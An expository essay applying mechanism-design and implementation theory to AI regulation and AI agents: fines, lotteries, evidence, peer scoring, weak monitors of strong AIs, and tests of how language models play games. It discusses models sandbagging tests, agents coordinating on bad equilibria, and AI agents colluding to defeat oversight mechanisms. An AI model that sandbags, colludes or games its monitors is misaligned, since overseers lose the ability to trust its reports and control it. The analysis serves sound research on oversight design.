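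The theorem shows that some small doubts are harmful, but not necessarily all. The bad equilibrium above requires the developer to be willing to infer the value of its own licence from what a rival does. If it were sure of that value, it would buy at 12 whatever the rival did. A developer could plausibly be that sure about an established product, but much less plausibly about a new kind of model that nobody has sold yet.

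### Laboratory tests with people

In the main experiment by Fehr and colleagues, buyers could announce values from 100 to 300. A buyer who announced v paid 70 + 0.75(v − 100), unless the seller challenged the announcement. A challenged buyer paid a fine of 250 and could then buy the good for 5 more than the announced value. If the buyer bought it, the seller received the price and the fine. If the buyer refused, the seller also had to pay 250.

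Suppose the good is worth 260 and the buyer announces 240, which lowers the price from 190 to 175. After a challenge, the buyer can have the good for 245 and gain 15. If the buyer refuses, the buyer gives up that 15 and the seller loses 745, which is the sum of the price, the buyer's fine and the seller's own fine. A buyer who would give up slightly more than two cents to make the seller lose a dollar will refuse.

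Most people in the experiment behaved like this buyer. Buyers were very likely to retaliate against justified challenges, sellers challenged small lies only about 20% of the time, and small lies were common. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) reports a separate experiment in which such mechanisms failed to produce the truth in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew the value perfectly.

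A larger fine can be a disadvantage when a developer will accept a loss to hurt its rival, although in the standard theory it never is. In the licence game, refusing at 12 costs the developer 2 and the rival 40, so a developer that would pay five cents to take a dollar from its rival will refuse. If the regulator cuts both fines and the reward to 3, lying is still unprofitable, but retaliation costs the developer 33 cents for each dollar the rival loses.

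Fehr and colleagues redesigned their game so that the seller also announced a value, at the same time as the buyer, and immediately paid a fine if the two announcements differed. A seller fined because the buyer lied has a grievance and is more willing to challenge. The new game produced high rates of truth-telling. But for some degrees of vengefulness, it has an equilibrium in which both sides announce 240 when the value is 260, which is the kind of false agreement that full implementation is meant to exclude. The original game has only truthful equilibria under the same conditions.

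Yi-Chun Chen, Richard Holden, Takashi Kunimoto, Yifei Sun and Tom Wilkening responded to these difficulties in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (2023). In the first stage of their two-stage games, the players report the state simultaneously, so a rival can't abandon its own information after hearing the developer's report. Chen and colleagues prove that such games can fully implement any goal with one outcome per state and withstand small doubts, provided each player is sure of its own preferences. The games also performed well in laboratory experiments.

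### A staged compromise without fines

Some staged games need no payments. In *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) consider two players who must agree on one option from a continuous range. An option's score for each player is the share of all options that the player likes no better than it, and the goal is to maximize the lower of the two scores.

Suppose a developer and an auditor must set a usage limit between 0 and 100. The developer wants it as high as possible and the auditor as low as possible, so the compromise is 50. If the auditor instead ranked limits by how close they were to 50, the compromise would rise to about 67. But 50 would not have fallen in either player's ranking, so the goal is not monotonic.

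In the game, the developer proposes a set of limits. The auditor either picks one or replies with a set at least as large, from which the developer must pick. With the original preferences, if the developer proposes everything from 60 to 100, the auditor replies with 0 to 40 and the developer picks 40. If the developer proposes 50 to 100, the auditor can do no better than 50. A narrower proposal hurts the developer because it lets the auditor reply with a narrower set. The regulator doesn't need to know either player's preferences, but the players must know each other's.

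### Accepting a small chance of error

A designer can also settle for *virtual implementation*, in which the right outcome occurs with probability close to one. Suppose the regulator replaces "full licence at 10" with a lottery that gives this outcome 98% of the time, a licence at 12 another 1% of the time, and no licence in the remaining 1%. If a second lottery gave a licence at 12 instead of no licence, a developer with a value of 10 would lose 0.02 on average from the change, and one with a value of 14 would gain 0.02. Because the developer's preference between the lotteries now depends on its value, it is a possible whistle-blower, and the adjusted goal passes the monotonicity test.

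Maskin and Sjostrom report that the same device lets a designer approximate any goal that depends only on the players' rankings, as long as there are at least three players and none is indifferent among all the outcomes. Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima showed how to do this without an integer game. The players report the state many times, each report decides a small share of the probability, and the designer fines whoever lies first. Because each lie gains so little, the fine can be small, which would suit a regulator with limited powers. The drawback is that players must rule out a long series of bad strategies, one after another, and trust the others to do the same.

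The approximation also relies on players responding to very small differences in payoff. The developer in the example has to act on a gain of 0.02, or $20,000 on a licence worth millions. Aghion and colleagues cite Matthew Jackson's point that the method can fail if players' attitudes to lotteries depart slightly from the standard theory. They add that the designer must implement outcomes that everyone knows are wasteful. Withholding one licence in a hundred may be tolerable, but few safety regulators could defend a rule that sometimes releases an unsafe model on purpose.

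### When no player's preferences depend on safety

All of these methods work only if someone's preferences change with the state. Once the insurer excludes AI accidents from its policies, every player's payoffs are the same whether or not the model is safe, so stages, fines and lotteries cannot make the release goal implementable.

A designer might still be able to implement the goal if some players prefer to be honest. Savva and colleagues describe a *partially honest* player as one who deceives the designer only when the truth would prevent a material gain. Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen proved in 2012 that if there are three or more players and at least one is partially honest, a designer can implement every goal that satisfies the no-veto-power condition, even if it isn't monotonic. The designer doesn't need to know which player is partially honest. In Maskin's mechanism, a player who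 has joined the others in reporting a false state can name the true one instead without changing the outcome, and a partially honest player would do so.

Their theorem does not cover the failed release goal, which violates the no-veto-power condition. All three players rank release first when the model is unsafe, but the regulator still wants to restrict it. In Maskin's mechanism, all three could truthfully report that the model is unsafe and the regulator would still release it. If they all announce "release, unsafe", they trigger the integer game, and the winner chooses release.

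A regulator that can impose fines may still be able to implement the goal. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, show that two or more players with a slight preference for honesty are enough to implement any goal with one outcome per state, under a condition they call "separable punishment". For the failed release goal, the regulator could ask players 1 and 2 for the state simultaneously, follow player 2's report, and fine player 2 by 2 if the reports differ. Player 1 cannot affect the outcome, so even a slight preference for honesty makes it report truthfully. Player 2 would gain 1 from an improper release but lose 2 by contradicting player 1, so it tells the truth too.

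This is a weak safeguard if the players meet repeatedly. Both would be better off if player 1 always said "safe" and player 2 followed, and player 1 might give up a slight preference for honesty in return for a higher payoff in every round.

Altruism does not rescue a goal that fails the monotonicity test, as honesty can, at least for the altruists that Savva and colleagues studied. Any goal that can be implemented with those altruists can also be implemented with selfish players. The "king-maker" rule, under which one player names another, who then chooses the outcome, is efficient but can be implemented only with the selfish players. Earlier studies reached more favourable conclusions about altruism, but mostly for partial implementation.

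### Evidence that players cannot forge

Evidence also helps, by changing what the players can do in each state. In 2012 Elchanan Ben-Porath and Barton Lipman, and separately Navin Kartik and Olivier Tercieux, extended implementation theory to players who can back their statements with proof. A goal can then be implemented even if it depends on facts that affect nobody's preferences, as long as the available evidence differs between the states.

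Suppose an unsafe model leaves a test log that all three players can obtain, and that nobody can produce such a log for a safe model. The regulator restricts release if anyone submits the log and allows it otherwise. If only some players submit it, each of them receives 2 and each of the others pays 2. When the model is unsafe and nobody else submits the log, a player gets 4 by submitting it (2 from restricted release plus the reward) and 3 by withholding it. When at least one other player submits it, withholding it yields 0 and submitting it yields at least 2. Every player therefore submits the log whatever the others do, and no money changes hands. This mechanism has exactly one equilibrium in each state, so it achieves the goal that stages, fines and lotteries could not.

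If proof existed only for safe models, the regulator would not need payments. It could restrict release by default, and any player would hand over the proof to lift the restriction. But a test can reveal a dangerous ability more easily than it can prove that a model has none.

A developer can also avoid creating the log by never running the test. The regulator then again can't tell the two states apart, so it has to require the test and have someone other than the developer keep the results.

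## Checking mechanisms proposed for AI systems

An AI system can hide evidence of its ability by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot forge such evidence by passing a test that is beyond its ability. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory of AI agents on this asymmetry.

The designer doesn't know what an agent wants or what it can do. An agent's type covers its preferences, its beliefs, the actions it can take and the information it will receive. The agent first claims a type, which must be one whose tests it could pass. It then receives a recommendation and some further private information, and acts. The rewards have to deter the combination of lying and disobedience, because an agent might understate its abilities and then ignore the recommendation meant for a weaker system.

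One application is to sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Suppose the designer uses test results to decide how much freedom to give a model. If more capable models are also less biased, the designer can do as well as if it knew each model's ability and bias. If they are more biased, the test results don't help, and the designer should offer every model the same permitted actions.

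Unwanted equilibria can arise when several agents interact, and Bergemann and colleagues leave robust full implementation to future work. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* extends their model to agents whose current conduct affects their later permissions, but it also provides only partial implementation. Anyone using these designs therefore has to check them for unwanted equilibria.

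### Peer scoring and its second equilibrium

In one example, two agents must each take action 1 or action 0, and each action is right half the time. If action 1 is right, both agents have type H. If action 0 is right, one agent has type H and the other has type L, and each agent is equally likely to be the one with type L. The human gets a payoff of 1 if both agents take the right action and 0 otherwise, but both agents always prefer action 1.

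The human cannot check which action is right, so it rewards each agent for how well its report predicts the other's report. An agent of type H believes that the other is H with probability 2/3, and an agent of type L is sure that the other is H. If β(x) is the probability that an agent of the reported type gives to the other being x, the score is 2β(x) minus the sum of the squares of these probabilities, where x is what the other reports. Two reports of H, for example, earn each agent 2(2/3) − (4/9 + 1/9) = 7/9. The scores are:

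| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports H** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports L** | 1 | −1 |

The mechanism requires both agents to take action 1 if both report H, and action 0 otherwise. It imposes an unlimited penalty for disobedience and cancels whatever an agent gains from the action itself, so the agents' incentives depend only on the scores.

If the other agent is honest, an agent of type H has an expected score of (2/3)(7/9) + (1/3)(1/9) = 5/9 for telling the truth and (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(−1) = 1/3 for lying. An agent of type L has an expected score of 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. Telling the truth raises either type's expected score by 2/9, so honesty is an equilibrium, and it gives the human a payoff of 1.

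The following calculation is not in Bergemann and colleagues' paper. Suppose that agent 1 always reports L and agent 2 always reports H, whatever their types. Agent 1 gets 1 and would get 7/9 by switching to H. Agent 2 gets 1/9 and would get −1 by switching to L. Neither gains by switching, so this is also an equilibrium. Both agents always take action 0, which is right half the time, and the human's payoff falls from 1 to 1/2. Agent 1 prefers this equilibrium to the honest one, where its average score is 2/3.

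Different scores would not help. The advantage of reporting H over reporting L changes linearly with the probability p that the other agent reports H. For honesty to be an equilibrium, this advantage must be at least zero at p = 2/3, the value type H expects, and at most zero at p = 1, the value type L expects. It must then be at least zero at p = 0. Under any scores that make honesty an equilibrium, reporting L is therefore a best response to an agent that always reports H, and reporting H is a best response to an agent that always reports L.

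Peer scores may still be useful in training. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Qiu and others in which training on answers ranked by peer scores restored most of the accuracy a model had lost when it was trained to deceive. A separate expert model supplied the probabilities used to compute the scores.

### Bayesian monotonicity

The counterpart of Maskin's condition under private information is *Bayesian monotonicity*. It concerns *deceptions*, which are rules that specify which type each type claims to be. For any deception that would change the outcome, the condition requires that some type of some player prefer an alternative to the deception's result, and that no type of that player want this alternative when everyone else is honest.

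Agent 2 can be this whistle-blower if the designer lets it replace its score with a bet that pays 1 if agent 1 reports L and 0 if agent 1 reports H. If agent 1 is honest, type H would expect 1/3 from the bet instead of 5/9 from its score, and type L would expect 0 instead of 1, so neither would take the bet. If agent 1 always reports L, the bet pays 1 instead of 1/9.

The bet eliminates that equilibrium, but another bad equilibrium remains, in which both agents ignore their types and report H with probability 5/6. Either report then has an expected payoff of 2/3, compared with 1/6 for the bet, so neither agent gains by deviating, and the human again gets 1/2.

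If the rewards depend only on what these two agents say and do, every finite game between them has an equilibrium in which both ignore their types. Their types affect what they believe about each other but not what they want. When both ignore their types, they are playing an ordinary finite game, which always has an equilibrium, possibly in random strategies. Neither agent gains by using its type, because the type no longer helps it predict the other's behaviour. Their actions then carry no information about the state, so the human gets at most 1/2. To do better in every equilibrium, the human needs rewards that depend on later information about the right action, or an agent whose preferences change with the state.

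In Whitmeyer's setting with independent types, payments can rule out every equilibrium except honesty. With two players and two equally likely types each, the extra payments form a game of matching pennies, in which one player gains when the reports match and the other gains when they differ. These payments average zero against an honest opponent, so they preserve the incentive to be honest. If they are large enough, they force each player to make each report about half the time, as honest players would. A player that cares only about its own type then faces the same odds as against an honest opponent, and does best by telling the truth.

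This method cannot be used for peer scoring, because Whitmeyer's proof requires the agents' types to be independent and peer scoring works only because they are correlated. Whitmeyer also assumes that different types have different preferences, which is not the case in peer scoring.

### Coupled rewards

Another design by Bergemann and colleagues has only one equilibrium. Two agents each choose a number, and the human wants both numbers to equal the state θ, which the agents know and the human does not. Agent i would rather choose θ + b_i, where b_i is its bias. The human's loss is the sum of the two squared errors. The human doesn't know the biases but knows a curve on which they lie, such as b_2 = −b_1.

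For this curve, their formula reduces to a fine on disagreement. Each agent loses (1/η − 1)D²/2, where D is the difference between the two numbers and η is a small positive number that the designer chooses. With η = 0.1, the fine is 4.5D².

Suppose the biases are 0.3 and −0.3. Without the fine, each agent misses θ by 0.3 and the human's loss is 0.18. With the fine, the agents choose θ + 0.03 and θ − 0.03, and the loss falls to 0.0018. From there, an agent that moved slightly towards its own ideal would gain 0.54 per unit of movement and pay 0.54 per unit in extra fines. Each agent has a single best reply to any choice by the other, and only one pair of choices are best replies to each other, so there is no bad equilibrium. The designer can bring the loss as close to zero as they like by reducing η.

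The design depends on knowing the curve. The fine only makes the agents agree, and they agree on the right number because their biases cancel. If the biases were 0.3 and −0.1, the same fine would leave errors of 0.12 and 0.08, and a smaller η could not bring the loss below 0.02. If both biases were 0.3, the agents would never disagree, and the loss would stay at 0.18. Two copies of one model could easily share the same bias in this way. Each agent must also know the state, and it must know the other's bias, which it can work out from its own bias and the curve. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot reach the ideal outcome if the biases may lie anywhere, and they leave the best design for that case open.

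### How language models play

All these results assume that agents respond to incentives as the theory predicts. The easiest test is a game in which honesty is best whatever the others do. An example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders should bid what the item is worth to them.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran such auctions with three bidders and values such as 40, 65 and 90. The winning bid was truthful in 1 of 30 runs with Llama 3.1 8B and in all 30 with Llama 4 Scout. Both models are old and small. The bidder with the highest value won every time, so a designer who checked only the outcomes would have missed the difference. But the test was lenient, because with a gap of 25 between the top two values, a winner could bid well below its value and still win at the same price.

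Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested more recent models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although stronger ones have since appeared. Five agents ranked five partners, such as employers or schools, and knew everyone's preferences. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, rules, preferences and story. One set of rules was deferred acceptance, a procedure in which honest ranking is always best for the agents submitting the lists. In the settings comparable to an earlier experiment with people, 95% of the models' lists under this procedure were honest, compared with about 55% of people's. Under a variant that sometimes rewards lying, the figures were 87% for the models and about 70% for people.

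The models did not always follow the theory. Under top trading cycles, another procedure in which honesty is always best, Gemini's rate was mostly between 70% and 90%. The models' written reasoning sometimes included the procedure's name and best strategy, although the instructions gave neither. The models may have been recalling textbook results, which would not help them with a mechanism that a regulator had just invented.

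The way a designer presents a game also affects how models play it. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested second-price auctions on four older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B), chosen because they still made mistakes. With values from $0 to $49, the models bid too low by an average of $0.50 to $5.30. When the price instead rose step by step and each bidder only had to decide whether to stay in, the average shortfall was $0.10 to $1.20. Explaining that a bid decides whether the bidder wins, not what it pays, cut the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95. Prompting the models to think about what the other bidders would do raised it from $3.16 to $3.93.

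Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bid almost exactly truthfully under the standard wording. But when Zhu and colleagues described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of these cases, it had correctly worked out the best bid for a different kind of auction, in which winners pay their own bids. GPT-5 was unaffected. A designer should therefore test a mechanism's exact wording on the models that will use it.

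Maskin's mechanism and peer scoring demand more of agents than these auctions do, because an agent's best message depends on what it expects the others to send. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on games of this kind. It tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built on simple two-player games. The models ranged from small ones such as Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest about a year ago. They failed to choose the socially best action in 39% of cases.

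That total mixes two kinds of failure. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the theory predicts defection, the socially bad choice. Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated in 2% of these scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 98%. The payoffs in the scenario evidently did not capture everything that influenced Claude's choices, so a designer who calculated fines from them would have misjudged how Claude would act. In a Stag Hunt, joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria, and both players prefer joint cooperation. The models chose cooperation only 57% of the time on average, and GPT-5.2 only 31%. A designer therefore cannot count on AI agents to settle on the equilibrium they all prefer.

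### Allowing for mistakes

If agents make mistakes, a designer should also care about what happens just outside equilibrium. In *Safe Implementation*, Malachy Gavan and Antonio Penta (2025) have the designer specify, for each state, the outcomes it wants and a wider set it can tolerate. The mechanism must fully implement the outcomes the designer wants, and the result must stay tolerable if a limited number of players depart from equilibrium.

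Maskin's mechanism fails this test in the earlier example of the two businesses and the insurer. Suppose the model is unsafe, all three honestly announce "restricted release, unsafe", and the regulator can tolerate restricted release or a hold but not full release. The mechanism lets the insurer ask for full release, because an insurer would not want an unsafe model fully released. If the insurer asks by mistake, the regulator fully releases the unsafe model.

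No other game can fix this without changing the goal. If every departure by a single player from the honest equilibrium must lead to restricted release or a hold, no player has a reason to depart when the model is safe either, because all three prefer restricted release to a hold in both states. The same strategies would then also be an equilibrium for a safe model and would restrict it needlessly. The regulator has to accept either that possibility or the risk that one mistake releases an unsafe model.

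Harsh deterrents have a similar drawback. In another design by Bergemann and colleagues, a weak AI monitor learns a strong AI's bias and picks the strong AI's rewards from a menu. The right action lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Because the monitor may also be biased, the menu gives the strong AI an incentive to take an extreme action whenever the monitor misstates the strong AI's bias. Honesty is then the monitor's only best choice, even though the human knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

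But an honest monitor can misjudge the strong AI's bias. Suppose it underestimates the bias by 0.1, and the extreme action is 1.6, which is enough to deter monitors with a bias of up to 0.1. By the paper's formulas, the strong AI then takes the extreme action in a tenth of cases, and the human's average loss is about 0.051. Without the extreme actions, the same misjudgement would cause a loss of 0.01.

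### Collusion

A Nash equilibrium rules out only gains by a player who deviates alone, so a mechanism that works in every Nash equilibrium may still fail when a group deviates together. In Maskin's mechanism, the two businesses can break an honest agreement that a model is unsafe by both changing their announcements. This triggers the integer game, where one of them names the highest number and asks for release, and both gain.

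Peer scoring has the same weakness. If both agents agree to always report H, each scores 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 when both report honestly, and the human's payoff falls to 1/2. The agreement is not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could score 1 by switching to L. But if the agents meet repeatedly and can see each other's past reports, switching raises an agent's score by 2/9 once and may lower it by 1/9 in every later round, so patient agents have reason to keep the agreement.

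*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (January 2026) proposes borrowing remedies from competition law and other human institutions. These remedies include sanctions, monitoring and audits, changes to the market's rules, and leniency for colluders who report the others. Leniency fits implementation theory best because it gives each colluder a reason to break the agreement on its own. In the peer-scoring example, the reward for exposing the agreement would have to exceed what the agent expects to lose in later rounds. The designer should also require evidence, such as message logs, or agents could profit by inventing agreements.

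Sanctions are harder to apply to AI agents than to companies. An operator can copy, modify or replace an agent, so a penalty tied to one agent's identity may never reach whoever benefits from the collusion. It can also be hard to tell which agent is responsible when collusive behavior emerges without explicit agreement.
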